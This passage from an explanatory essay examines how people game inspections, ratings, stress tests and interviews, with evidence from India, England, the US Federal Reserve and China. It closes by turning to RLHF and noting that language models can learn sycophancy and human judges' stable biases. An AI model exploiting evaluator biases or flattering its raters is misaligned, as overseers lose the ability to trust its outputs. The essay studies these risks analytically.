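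Across all stations with checkpoints, night accidents fell by 17 percent and night deaths by 25 percent compared with the control group during the campaign and the 90 days after it. (Banerjee and colleagues attribute these figures to rotating checkpoints in their abstract, but their results give them for fixed and rotating checkpoints together.) With rotating checkpoints alone, accidents fell by 35 percent and deaths by 36 percent, though the fall in deaths is less certain. Fixed checkpoints had much smaller effects, which could be due to chance. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints is statistically clear for accidents but not for deaths.

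The results suggest that drivers learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints by taking other roads. At a fixed location, police caught fewer drunk drivers per night when they held checkpoints more often, but accidents in the area did not clearly fall. At rotating locations, the number caught per night didn't drop in this way, although police spent many of those nights at places that their chiefs considered less productive.

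After the campaign, the researchers asked every station to hold one more checkpoint, at its second-best location. Compared with the control group, police caught 63 percent fewer drunk drivers in areas that had had rotating checkpoints and 32 percent fewer in areas that had had fixed checkpoints, where the campaign had never checked that road. Drivers who met police on the main road had probably concluded that the second road was risky too. A checkpoint can therefore deter drunk driving on roads it doesn't cover while drivers are unsure where the police will be, but this effect lasted only about 39 days. Only 109 stations held the final checkpoint, though the researchers found no sign that the rate differed between groups.

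### What repeated checks teach people

People can learn from repeated checks when and where to expect the next one, and also how to pass it without complying. A random schedule hides only the time and place, so vendors in Chile could still see at every visit that inspectors were lenient toward fish that they, the vendors, described as frozen. This may be why frequent visits seemed to lose their effect in Chile, while rotating checkpoints in India kept theirs. The comparison is tentative because neither experiment measured the effect of frequency precisely.

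This distinction limits how far these results support using unpredictable human judges. A retired head teacher who reads every annual report is like an inspector who comes every day. Teachers already know when she will judge them, so they only have to learn what she likes. Randomly choosing a few reports to check against school records would be closer to the Indian checkpoints, because the check itself would be hard to game. If she read the reports in a random order or varied the day she marked them, teachers could still learn that she is fond of struggling pupils.

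A policy can also use a random schedule without being secret. Banerjee and colleagues used their estimates of drivers' beliefs to simulate campaigns with 20 checkpoints in each police area. The best unannounced campaign lasted 100 days, put 12 of the 20 checkpoints away from the main road, and cut drunk driving by 67 percent. Announcing the campaign in advance raised this to 72 percent, because police no longer had to use checkpoints to alert drivers. If drivers knew from long experience how police divided their checkpoints among roads and how long campaigns lasted, the best campaign lasted only 20 days, put 90 percent of its checkpoints on the main road, and cut drunk driving by 97 percent.

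In the first two simulations, the police chose the nights at random. In the last one, they held a checkpoint on all 20 nights, so drivers could be unsure only which road it would be on. Part of the improvement in that simulation comes from drivers knowing that the campaign would last 20 days, since drivers in Rajasthan had expected it to end within a few days. The researchers also considered testing an announcement in the field, but could not guarantee that it would reach every driver in time.

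## Hospital ratings and bank stress tests before and after disclosure

In Kenya, researchers could decide at random who saw a scoring rule. Public bodies usually disclose a rule to everyone at once and change other things at the same time, which makes the effect of disclosure harder to isolate. This problem affects two well-documented cases, the star ratings of English hospitals in the early 2000s and the stress tests that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs on large banks. Both cases are mainly about secrecy, because formulas determined most of the results, but for several years the Federal Reserve's supervisors could also reject a bank's plans based on their own judgment.

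### Star ratings for English hospitals

From 2001, the UK Department of Health published an annual star rating for each hospital trust in England's National Health Service (NHS), condensing about 50 targets and indicators into a single score. A poor score shamed the trust in public, and its managers could lose their jobs. *Targets, inspections, and transparency* (Bevan and Hood, 2004) reports that in the first two years managers knew the ratings would reflect the government's stated priorities, but learned little more until about a week before publication. In the third year, an inspectorate, the Commission for Health Improvement, took over the ratings. In response to demands for transparency, it published lists of the targets during the year they covered. Some people wanted the full scoring method before each year began.

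Bevan and Hood thought that would be a mistake. (Bevan had run the commission's office for performance information until September 2003.) They compared it to putting a sign on every speed camera showing when it was switched on and what speed would trigger it. They preferred the principle of the unseen examination, and thought managers in the first two years had been in much the same position as students who have to study the whole syllabus.

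They suggested making the weight given to each target unpredictable too. Their example was a Soviet nail factory, probably mythical, that made only enormous nails because planners set its target in tonnes. A manager who didn't know whether the planners would weigh the nails or count them would have had to make a sensible mixture of sizes. They also favored random unannounced visits and making it hard for managers to find out who would assess them.

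They wanted to keep targets, which they considered the worst way of controlling performance except for all the others. They also did not want to rely entirely on randomness. Announcing an inspection in advance can lead an organization to examine itself carefully, and they warned that too much unpredictability would produce "fatalistic, lottery playing responses" instead of good management.

An example shows why managers might respond in this way. Suppose a hospital meets 40 of its 50 targets. If officials score all 50, it gets 80 out of 100. If they score only five, drawn at random, it still gets 80 on average, but it has a 31 percent chance of a perfect score and a 26 percent chance of 60 or less. Meeting one more target adds 2 points on average under either scheme, but under the random draw it adds nothing nine times out of ten. A manager who could lose her job over one bad year may conclude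 that whether she keeps it depends mostly on the draw.

### How trusts gamed the targets

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected the available evidence on gaming. One target required ambulances to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of responses declines fairly smoothly as response times get longer, but some trusts' records had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. The commission found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their times. Trusts also differed in which emergencies they classified as life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10 percent of emergency calls in this category and others more than 50 percent.

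Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. Others brought in extra staff and canceled operations while officials were measuring performance. A separate target limited how long patients could wait on a trolley for a bed, and some hospitals met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. According to official figures for 2004–05, hospitals met the four-hour target for 96 percent of patients, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey reported being dealt with in that time. Gaming may not explain the whole gap, because many hospitals had outdated systems for recording times and patients may misremember how long they waited.

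In the most harmful example, an eye department met its target for new outpatients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organizations had gamed a target. The lower figure comes from spot checks at 41 trusts, which found that three had deliberately misreported their waiting lists. The higher figure comes from ambulance trusts. The national rate is unknown because nobody systematically audited the data, even though much of it came from the organizations that officials were rating. Bevan and Hood call this lack of auditing the "audit hole" and note that a suspicious reader might think the government preferred not to look.

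The targets also seem to have brought real improvements. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 percent did, and auditors found evidence that patients were more satisfied. At the end of March 2003, hardly anyone in England had officially waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10 percent of patients on waiting lists in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. Bevan and Hood could not tell how far gaming offset these gains.

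### What the hospital record can show

The comparison with the rest of the UK is the paper's best evidence, but it isn't about disclosure. The other three countries had no star ratings, public shaming or direct sanctions for missing targets, so the comparison tests the combined effect of all three.

Nobody measured how much trusts gamed in the first two years compared with the third, so we can't test the effect of disclosure. Some gaming began before officials published the list. By 2001, three trusts had been improperly adjusting their waiting lists for about three years or more, which means they started before the first star ratings. The ambulance target was also already known, since it had existed since 1996. Bevan and Hood wrote in 2004 that managers in the first two years had known the key targets, though not exactly how officials would assess them.

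Along with the disclosure, a different body took over the ratings, the ratings covered more kinds of trust, and the limits on waiting times became stricter. Inspectors from the commission also uncovered some of the gaming, so part of any apparent increase could reflect better detection. Bevan and Hood expected honest managers to turn to gaming as they learned that honesty put them at a disadvantage, which would make gaming grow over time even if nothing else changed. Their statement that transparency "seems to have exacerbated" gaming is therefore a plausible guess.

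Random weights would have helped only with work that officials might measure. The eye department neglected its follow-up patients because no target covered them, and randomly reweighting the existing targets would have given it no reason to stop. If the department had known only that the government cared about waiting times, it might have worried that follow-ups would count.

Bevan and Hood also wanted more in-person inspection, partly because it can cover more than the ratings do. None of the worst failures of care they discuss would have lowered a trust's star rating. In one, a Bristol hospital had very high death rates among children who underwent heart surgery. Its staff were distressed about this and might have told a visitor. In American and Australian nursing homes, inspectors rarely complete a visit without a useful tip-off from a member of staff. This suggests that a human judge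 can notice problems that no metric covers, though it depends on somebody being willing to talk.

Bevan and Hood's best example of the value of secrecy is the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on deaths in general practices, run on historical data, would have identified him in 1988. But he seems to have been able to stop killing when he had reason to think he was under suspicion. Bevan and Hood think he would probably have stayed below the threshold for an investigation if he had known it.

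### Why the Federal Reserve kept its models secret

The Federal Reserve first ran stress tests on large banks in 2009. Its staff imagine a severe recession and use models to project each bank's losses and income. Since 2020, the results have helped to determine how much capital a bank must hold. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the formula:

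stress capital buffer = (starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio) + four quarters of planned dividends.

A bank's capital ratio is its common equity divided by its risk-weighted assets, and dividends are measured as a percentage of the same assets. For example, if the ratio falls from 12 percent to 9.5 percent in the imagined recession and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5 percent, its buffer is 2.5 plus 0.5, or 3 percent.

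The Federal Reserve published the recession scenario each year before the stress test, and from 2019 it released lists of the key variables in each model, but it withheld the complete equations. American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* explains that the Fed worried publishing them would let banks "game the result" to lower their capital requirements, making the tests a less meaningful guide to how banks would withstand unforeseen shocks.

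Suppose two types of loan would each lose 6 percent in a severe recession, but the model predicts 4 percent for the first and 8 percent for the second. A bank with 500 billion dollars of risk-weighted assets moves 10 billion dollars from the second type to the first. Its projected losses fall by 400 million dollars, or 0.08 percent of those assets, but its real losses in a recession would be the same. As Leitner and Williams argued, secrecy removes the reason to make such a move, because the bank doesn't know which loans have lower predicted losses.

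Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), staff at the Federal Reserve, describe two other drawbacks of disclosure in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*. It could contribute to a "model monoculture", which would be dangerous if banks copied the official models and so shared their blind spots. Consulting the public could also delay changes to the models while risks build up in areas the models treat too leniently.

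### Rejecting a bank's plan on judgment

For most of the 2010s, the Federal Reserve could also object to a bank's capital plan on qualitative grounds. A bank could have enough capital in the projections and still fail because supervisors thought its planning was poor. In 2014, they rejected Citigroup's plan on these grounds, partly because they doubted that the bank could project losses across its global business. They accepted its next plan a year later.

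This was the closest thing in either case to the retired head teacher's marks. Each bank got only one verdict a year, far too few to detect a small bias by comparing results. But supervisors who reject a plan also have to tell the bank what was wrong with it, and a bank can learn more from one reason than from hundreds of bare marks. Citigroup may have passed in 2015 because it had become better at planning, or because it had learned what supervisors wanted to see. The verdicts alone are not enough to tell which.

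In 2019, the Federal Reserve withdrew the qualitative objection for most banks, saying that the largest ones had improved their capital planning. Examiners continued to assess capital planning as part of ordinary supervision. The withdrawal therefore doesn't show whether banks had learned to game the supervisors' judgment.

### The lawsuit and the published models

Banks and their supporters complained that the tests were secretive and that capital requirements changed unpredictably from year to year. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, came to share this view. In American Banker, Volkova quotes her criticizing "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of any meaningful way to appeal.

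In December 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would make its stress tests more transparent. Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news article, that trade groups representing banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs sued it the same month, seeking more transparency and a say in its rulemaking. In a Federal Reserve announcement (2025), Bowman said that the commitment to transparency had been "an effort to avoid litigation". So legal pressure at least partly prompted the decision to disclose, and the decision doesn't imply that officials had found gaming to be a minor risk.

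In October 2025, the Federal Reserve published the equations, variables and coefficients of its stress test models and proposed to consult the public every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. A change would count as important if it could move one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points or the average by 0.1.

The proposal also moved the test's balance sheet date from December 31 to September 30. Since the Federal Reserve planned to publish its draft scenarios around October 15, banks would see them too late to rearrange their assets for that year's test. This protects the scenarios from gaming but not the models, because a bank that knows which loans' losses a model underestimates can buy those loans at any time.

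The governors approved the proposal by six votes to one, with Michael Barr dissenting. Barr (2025), *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, argued that disclosure would turn the test into an "ossified exercise" offering "illusory comfort". He expected its projections to become too optimistic because banks would game the test and the modelers themselves would make less conservative choices.

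In February 2026, the governors voted to leave every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027, so that the models could first be revised to reflect public comments. Barr dissented again. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), he described the freeze as an example of the stagnation he had predicted, since the buffers would no longer reflect the banks' latest risks. This is fair evidence that consultation slows the process, but it is not evidence about gaming.

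All 32 banks passed the June 2026 test, and their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points. Kyle Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that this was the smallest decline since the Federal Reserve reformed the tests in 2020. The results had no effect on capital requirements, so banks had little to gain from studying the published models to game the test. The Federal Reserve (2026) attributed the improvement to higher interest income, due partly to banks' recent performance and partly to a smaller fall in interest rates in the scenario. In February, Barr had complained that model changes were making the test less severe.

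The governors adopted the final rules on September 29, 2026, again by six votes to one, with Barr against (Federal Reserve, 2026). According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, the rules are largely the same as the proposals and settle which models the 2027 test will use. That test should be the first to set capital requirements with models that banks have been able to study in full.

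It will be difficult to isolate the effect of disclosure on bank stress tests. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will average each bank's two latest results. It will also test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks instead of one, and count whichever causes the larger loss. Other capital rules may change too, and Barr (2026) objected in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* that changes to those rules and to the stress tests would together lower requirements for common equity. If projected losses fall after 2027, the cause could be gaming, weaker models, safer banks or a milder scenario.

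Averaging alone might deal with much of the banks' complaint about volatility. The Federal Reserve expects the reforms as a whole to reduce year-to-year changes in capital requirements by about half. With a two-year average, the change from one year to the next is

(X₃ + X₂)/2 − (X₂ + X₁)/2 = (X₃ − X₁)/2,

where X₁, X₂ and X₃ are three successive results. If the results vary independently, this change is typically half as large as the change between two single results. So the Federal Reserve could have achieved a similar reduction while keeping its models secret. Averaging would not have removed any systematic errors in the models, though, and only somebody who can see a model can point those out.

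### Correcting errors, planning and appealing

There is a case for transparency even if people game published rules. Suppose a secret model overstates a bank's losses on 50 billion dollars of credit card debt by one percentage point. The bank then has to hold more capital to cover 500 million dollars of losses that would not occur. If it sees only the total, it may suspect a mistake but be unable to identify the faulty assumption. Aiken and colleagues expect disclosure to bring in corrections from banks, academics and financial analysts. They also expect banks to plan better once they know how a new line of business would affect their capital requirements, and investors to judge each bank's risks better.

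However, the people being judged have an incentive to report only the errors that hurt them. Suppose a model covers ten equally large types of loan, and overstates losses by one percentage point on five of them and understates them by one point on the other five, so its errors cancel out. If banks get the first five corrected and nobody mentions the rest, the model will understate losses by half a point on average. Academics and analysts could counteract this with their own comments, provided they examine the models as closely as the banks do.

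Fairness is also a separate reason for disclosure. Bowman argued that nobody should set capital requirements in a way "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny". A bank can't effectively challenge a calculation it isn't allowed to see, and neither can a hospital manager who loses her job over a rating. Bevan and Hood acknowledge that targets often appealed to hospital managers themselves. The alternative was what they call a "double-bind", in which managers pursue conflicting and partly unstated goals and fail whatever they do.

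Their compromise was to make targets transparent "in process and in retrospect but not in real time". Managers would know in advance how officials choose the measures, and could check and dispute their scores afterward. This suits a rating whose details can change every year, because publishing the old details need not reveal the new ones. It would work less well for bank models, which stay much the same from year to year. A bank given one year's equations so that it could appeal would also know most of the next year's.

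Supervisors also have defenses against gaming other than secrecy. An official quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, said that supervisors would "closely monitor changes in firms' portfolios" and make sure that banks hold enough capital for the risks they take. An examiner who saw a bank buying large amounts of assets that the models treat leniently could ask why, even though no published rule forbids it. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official whom Bao quotes, would rely on judgment much more. He wants the Federal Reserve to stop using the tests to set capital requirements and instead use them flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Supervisors would then regain some of the discretion they gave up in 2019, and banks would again have reason to ask what standard they had to meet.

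## Studies of people who influence interviewers, managers and analysts

A bank that fails on a supervisor's judgment has to ask what standard it missed. An employee can often skip that question, because managers tend to let their opinions show. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, modeled what happens when a firm relies on a manager's subjective evaluation. The people she evaluates have a reason to report what they expect her to believe instead of what they have found out. (AI researchers call similar behavior in language models sycophancy.)

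### How a fair boss gets yes-men

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a model in which a boss who is neither vain nor biased wants to know a number, such as next year's sales. An employee can research it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate. The boss has her own, less accurate estimate. If nobody will ever learn more about the number, she can only compare his report with her estimate and pay him more the closer they are. This is a reasonable way to reward effort, because a careful estimate will usually be closer to hers than a careless one. The method fails when the employee has some idea what she thinks.

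Suppose the employee's estimate S has a standard error of 10,000 units and the boss's has one of 20,000. He also picks up a hint H about her estimate, from a remark in a meeting perhaps, which is typically off by 10,000. If these errors are independent and neither of them knew anything about sales beforehand, the report that will probably come closest to the boss's estimate is

R = wH + (1 − w)S, where w = (σ_S² + σ_B²) / (σ_S² + σ_B² + σ_H²).

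The three σ's are the standard errors of his estimate, his boss's estimate and the hint, so w is 5/6. If his research suggests sales of 100,000 units and the hint is 60,000, he reports about 67,000. His honest estimate would be about 93,000, because her opinion is weak evidence about sales and deserves only 1/6 of the weight. She hears a number close to her own and probably takes it as confirmation.

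The hint also removes most of his reason to do the research. Suppose extra work would halve the variance of his estimate. Without a hint, this would reduce the expected squared gap between his report and her estimate by 10 percent. With the hint, the gap is already much smaller, and the extra work would reduce it by less than 2 percent.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its employees stay honest, even though they will then work less hard. He also expects firms with this problem to centralize their decisions more. The inefficiency arises even when workers are indifferent to risk, so it affects optimizers that don't respond to a coin toss between pay formulas.

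The model gives a good reason for the boss to keep her opinion to herself until she has heard the employee's, since an employee with no hint of it would report his own estimate. But her opinion is hard to keep secret in an office, and four hints with independent errors would raise the weight on it from 83 to 95 percent.

A firm may also worry that managers favor people they like. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) predicts that firms with this worry will make pay less sensitive to performance, attach wages to jobs, and allocate rewards through bureaucratic procedures, although these procedures are known to produce some inefficient results. On this theory, firms limit their managers' judgment because they expect people to game it. Supervising managers more closely is not an easy alternative, partly because it can turn them into yes-men.

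### The pooled evidence on interviews and appraisals

Psychologists use the term impression management for attempts to control how other people see you. Some tactics are self-focused, such as talking up your achievements. Others, called ingratiation, focus on the judge, such as agreeing with her opinions, complimenting her or doing her favors. Impression management can be honest or deceptive, so it is broader than gaming. In a 2007 study, Levashina and Campion found that between 85 and 99 percent of students had at least slightly embellished their image in interviews.

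Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, have measured the correlation between using these tactics and getting better ratings. A correlation of 0.2 means that someone who uses a tactic one standard deviation more than average typically gets a rating 0.2 standard deviations above average. In 2003, Higgins, Judge and Ferris pooled studies of influence tactics at work and found a correlation of 0.33 for ingratiation in laboratory studies and 0.21 in field studies. Their outcomes combined interview ratings, performance ratings and measures of career success. In *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a clearly larger one on how much people liked the ingratiator.

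In a 2009 meta-analysis by Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi, impression management had a correlation of 0.47 with interview ratings but only 0.15 with ratings of job performance.

The gap between these two numbers can serve as a measure of gaming, because interviewers are trying to predict job performance. Suppose they responded to nothing except how well a candidate would do the job, apart from random error. Impression management could then be related to interview ratings only because better workers happened to do more of it, and

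r(V, I) = r(V, P) × r(P, I) ≤ 0.15,

where V is the interview rating, I is impression management, P is job performance, and r is the correlation between two of them. The actual figure of 0.47 is more than three times this limit. If interview ratings had a correlation of 0.4 with performance (an assumed figure), two candidates who would do the job equally well but differed by one standard deviation in impression management would get ratings about 0.42 standard deviations apart.

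A careers adviser could detect a bias this large within a year, by hearing about roughly 44 interviews in which candidates used a single trick with that effect and 44 in which they didn't.

However, the gap understates how much people game interviews if impression management also raises performance ratings. Those ratings usually come from supervisors, whom employees can also impress, so the true relation between impression management and performance may be weaker than 0.15.

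A later meta-analysis found no such gap. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) pooled 18 articles published between 1990 and 2015. After correction for measurement error, impression management had a correlation of 0.22 with interview ratings and 0.24 with job performance ratings (0.16 and 0.21 uncorrected). The performance figure largely reflects employees who tried to impress the supervisors who rated them, so it may itself be a measure of gaming, and it doesn't show that people who impress interviewers go on to do better work. The interview figure suggests that 0.47 is too high an estimate for interviews in general.

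The type of tactic also matters.

| Type of tactic | Correlation with interview rating | Correlation with job performance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Self-focused | 0.24 | 0.18 (may be due to chance) |
| Focused on the judge | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Peck and Levashina had predicted this pattern. An interviewer has only a short meeting and a few documents to judge from, so a candidate's claims about his own ability carry weight. A supervisor has seen the employee work and is less likely to believe a boast. Her familiarity with his work protects her less when he agrees with her and does her favors, because he is trying to make her like him, not making claims she can check against his work. The figure of 0.25 comes from only four studies.

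The effects also vary widely between settings. Peck and Levashina estimate that the true correlation with interview ratings lies between −0.07 and 0.50 in the middle 80 percent of settings. Interviewers in some settings are barely influenced, while those in others are about as easy to impress as Barrick and colleagues' average suggests.

### Asking every candidate the same questions

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale. This format falls between holistic judgment and an explicit metric. A 2014 meta-analysis by Levashina and colleagues found that ratings in structured interviews correlated at 0.26 with self-promotion and 0.13 with tactics focused on the interviewer.

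Both figures are well below 0.47, but structure may not be the main reason that the effect of impression management is roughly half as large. Peck and Levashina got almost the same figures, 0.24 and 0.17, without limiting their analysis to structured interviews, so much of the apparent improvement could come from differences in which studies the researchers pooled. A convincing test would randomly assign candidates for the same job to structured or unstructured interviews, and then measure how well they did the job.

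*Interviewers' Sensitivity to Impression Management Tactics in Structured Interviews* reports that candidates' tactics had little weight in structured interviews compared with their job-related competencies. Of the tactics, self-promotion mattered most in interviews that asked candidates to describe their past behavior. This is unsurprising, since candidates describing past achievements can easily promote themselves but have little opportunity to compliment the interviewer.

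The same study found that experienced interviewers were neither more nor less sensitive to these tactics than others. If interviewers learned to recognize and discount the tactics, the experienced ones should have been less sensitive. They may not get the feedback they need to learn this, because they never find out how well the people they rejected would have done.

Structure makes a different kind of gaming easier. If an employer asks the same ten questions all year, early candidates can tell later ones what they are, and a rehearsed answer can earn full marks. Candidates would find it harder to prepare this way for an interviewer who chose her own questions. The employer could get both advantages by drawing the questions at random from a large set and scoring every answer on the same scale, as in Bentham's examination.

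Another approach is to have one person ask the questions and another give the rating. In Peck and Levashina's data, impression management correlated at 0.27 with ratings by the person it targeted and at 0.11 with ratings by an observer, and the lower figure could be due to chance. Peck and Levashina suggest that interviewers who must question, respond to and rate a candidate at the same time are too busy to separate the candidate's tactics from the substance. The comparison is suggestive at best, since only eight studies used observers and the margins of error overlap.

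### Good impressions and good work

None of these correlations shows that impression management caused the higher ratings, which could arise without any gaming. An applicant who has achieved more has more to promote. A salesman who charms his interviewer may charm customers too, in which case the interviewer is right to reward it. Peck and Levashina leave open whether impression management contaminates ratings or is a legitimate part of them. An employee who gets on well with his manager may receive better training and more interesting assignments, and his work may improve as a result.

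Impression management correlated with interview ratings at 0.36 among people already in the labor market but at 0.15 among students, although the two groups used it about equally often. Peck and Levashina think impression management may be a learned skill, as critics of human judgment would predict. But experienced workers also have more real accomplishments to talk about, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

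Lying is a clearer case of gaming, but it doesn't seem to help candidates much. *The Relation Between Deceptive Impression Management and Employment Interview Ratings*, a meta-analysis that separated deceptive tactics from honest ones, found that deception was, on average, effectively unrelated to interview ratings. Interviewers may see through the lies, or the lies may add little to what candidates could truthfully say.

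But a correlation near zero can also hide successful lying. Suppose half of the candidates lie, and they are weaker candidates who would have averaged 0.3 standard deviations below the others if they had told the truth. If lying raises their ratings by 0.3 standard deviations, both groups get the same average rating. Researchers would find no correlation between lying and ratings, even though lying had raised the liars' ratings. To rule this out, they would need a measure of ability that does not depend on the interview, or an experiment that assigned some people to lie.

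In a review of research on the social side of interviews, Melchers, Ingold and colleagues say there is only limited evidence on whether interviewers can detect the various kinds of self-presentation and whether self-presentation makes interviews less accurate. If every candidate embellishes equally, ratings rise but the ranking stays the same, so the employer hires the same people. Gaming does the most damage when weak candidates are better at it than strong ones, or more willing to do it.

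### Civil servants who did not know their evaluator

*Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of these problems by using a randomized experiment with local civil servants in China. Governments tend to rely on subjective evaluation for such jobs because each employee has many loosely defined tasks and his individual contribution is hard to measure (VoxDev, *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance*, 2022). The employee can then spend time improving his supervisor's opinion of him instead of doing useful work.

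De Janvry and colleagues found that the civil servants tried to influence their particular evaluator, partly by shifting effort toward tasks that mattered more to the evaluator or that the evaluator could more easily observe. This resembles the technician who does only the repairs his employer pays for, except that nobody had given the civil servants a formula. When they were uncertain who would evaluate them, they did less to influence particular evaluators and their work improved.

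An example shows why uncertainty could have this effect. An employee has time for one extra project, and one of two managers will rate him. A project that appeals only to the first manager would add 10 points to her rating of him and none to the second manager's. A more useful project would add 8 points to either rating. If he knows the first manager will rate him, he chooses the project she likes. If each manager is equally likely to rate him, that project adds only 5 points on average, so he chooses the more useful one.

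The employee in this example does not have to dislike risk. But as with rotating judges, the uncertainty protects only against catering to tastes that the possible evaluators don't share.

This experiment is the best evidence that people game holistic judges, because random assignment rules out the explanation that better employees simply impress more. It also gives limited support to the case for unpredictable judgment. The support is limited because the experiment made civil servants uncertain about who would judge them, not about what each possible judge liked, and it did not compare subjective evaluation with an explicit metric.

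### Credit analysts who overrode their model

In other cases, a person and a formula assess the same thing, and later events show which was more accurate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies used both human judgment and a formula to rate collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds whose income is divided among several layers of investors, called tranches. The top tranche takes losses only after all the others, so it can get the highest rating, AAA, even if the pool contains risky loans. Issuers want the largest possible AAA tranche because investors accept lower interest on it.

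In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading rating agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model implied, and that these upward adjustments grew over time. Suppose the model implies that 70 percent of a $1 billion pool can be AAA, but the agency allows 80 percent. The layers below the AAA tranche then absorb the first $200 million of losses instead of the first $300 million. If the pool loses $250 million, AAA investors lose $50 million, whereas they would have lost nothing under the model's limit.

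Adjustments like these are supposed to be an advantage of judgment, since an analyst may know something the model leaves out. But Griffin and Tang had difficulty explaining the adjustments with factors that should have mattered. The clearest pattern was that CDOs with smaller AAA tranches under the model got larger adjustments.

Good analysis could also produce this pattern. If the model makes random errors, the CDOs to which it assigns the smallest AAA tranches will include many whose tranches are too small, and a good analyst would enlarge those the most. The later downgrades are harder to explain this way. If analysts had enlarged the AAA tranche only where the pool was safer than the model implied, CDOs with large adjustments should have held up about as well as the rest, but their downgrades were more severe. The financial crisis alone doesn't explain this, because it affected CDOs with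 small adjustments too.

Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments with different financial incentives at one credit rating agency. The ratings division, which assigned the original ratings, made more favorable assumptions about CDOs than the surveillance department, which monitored them. The market's collapse in 2007, changes in the asset pools and delays between the two departments' reports did not account for the difference. CDOs for which the ratings division had made more favorable assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded later.

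The agency had the expertise to make less favorable assumptions, since one of its own departments was making them. This points to incentives as the problem. Issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their CDOs, so a strict agency could lose business. An issuer in this position does not need hundreds of verdicts to learn an analyst's tastes, because the analyst has the discretion to be generous and her employer wants her to be, in order to keep earning the issuer's fees.

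The findings do not show that the agency should have followed its model without exception. If issuers had known that analysts would never depart from the model, they would have had more reason to fill their pools with assets whose risks the model underestimated, like a bank that has seen the stress test equations. But the analysts' departures mainly favored issuers, so they could hardly have protected investors against this.

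### Pollution inspectors in Gujarat

Discretion worked much better in a study of environmental inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator, which normally decides for itself which factories to inspect. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a summary by the research network J-PAL. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for some of the plants, with the extra inspections assigned at random. These plants complied with the pollution rules only slightly more than the others.

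The regulator's choice of plants seems to explain why. Left to itself, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten inspections. Random inspections were less likely to reach the extreme polluters, which are the plants the regulator punishes. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues (2014) estimated from about 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator that the average inspection cost a plant only about half as much in the treatment group as in the control group.

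The researchers then used a model of the regulator and the plants to simulate other policies. In the simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times more than the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model because the experiment only added random inspections and never took away the regulator's discretion.

Duflo and colleagues also concluded that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted. But even poor information can make discretion valuable. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the regulator suspects 20 plants, only six of which are extreme polluters. If it assigns 100 inspections at random, about 10 will be at extreme polluters. If it inspects each suspect four times and spreads the other 20 inspections over the remaining plants, about 25 will be.

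This is compatible with the experiments in Chile and Rajasthan, where random inspections did better than predictable ones. Fish vendors and drunk drivers could move away from a predictable inspection, but a factory can't. The regulator in Gujarat also chose where to go based on what it believed about each plant, whereas a fixed checkpoint stays in the same place even after drivers have learned to avoid it.

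Discretion gives plants an incentive to look clean. In the example, a plant that gets off the list of suspects goes from four inspections a year to one every four years. The four extreme polluters that the regulator doesn't suspect are already inspected this rarely, and a regulator that inspected only its suspects would never find them. Some random inspections are therefore worthwhile even if each one catches less pollution, because no plant can avoid them by looking clean.

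## Experiments that train AI systems against human or randomized judges

Inspectors in Gujarat visit even a factory that the regulator strongly suspects only about ten times a year, so its owner has few verdicts to learn from. Developers who train language models on human approval (RLHF) have far more. HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains 160,800 training pairs of responses in which a person has picked the better one. By the earlier calculation, a learner needs about 1,540 verdicts to detect a trick worth a tenth of a standard deviation, so RLHF should reveal any stable biases in human judges that an optimizer can learn.

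### From verdicts to a trained model

RLHF usually works as follows.

1. A language model that can already write reasonable answers produces several answers to each of many prompts.
2. People rate the answers or choose the better of two.
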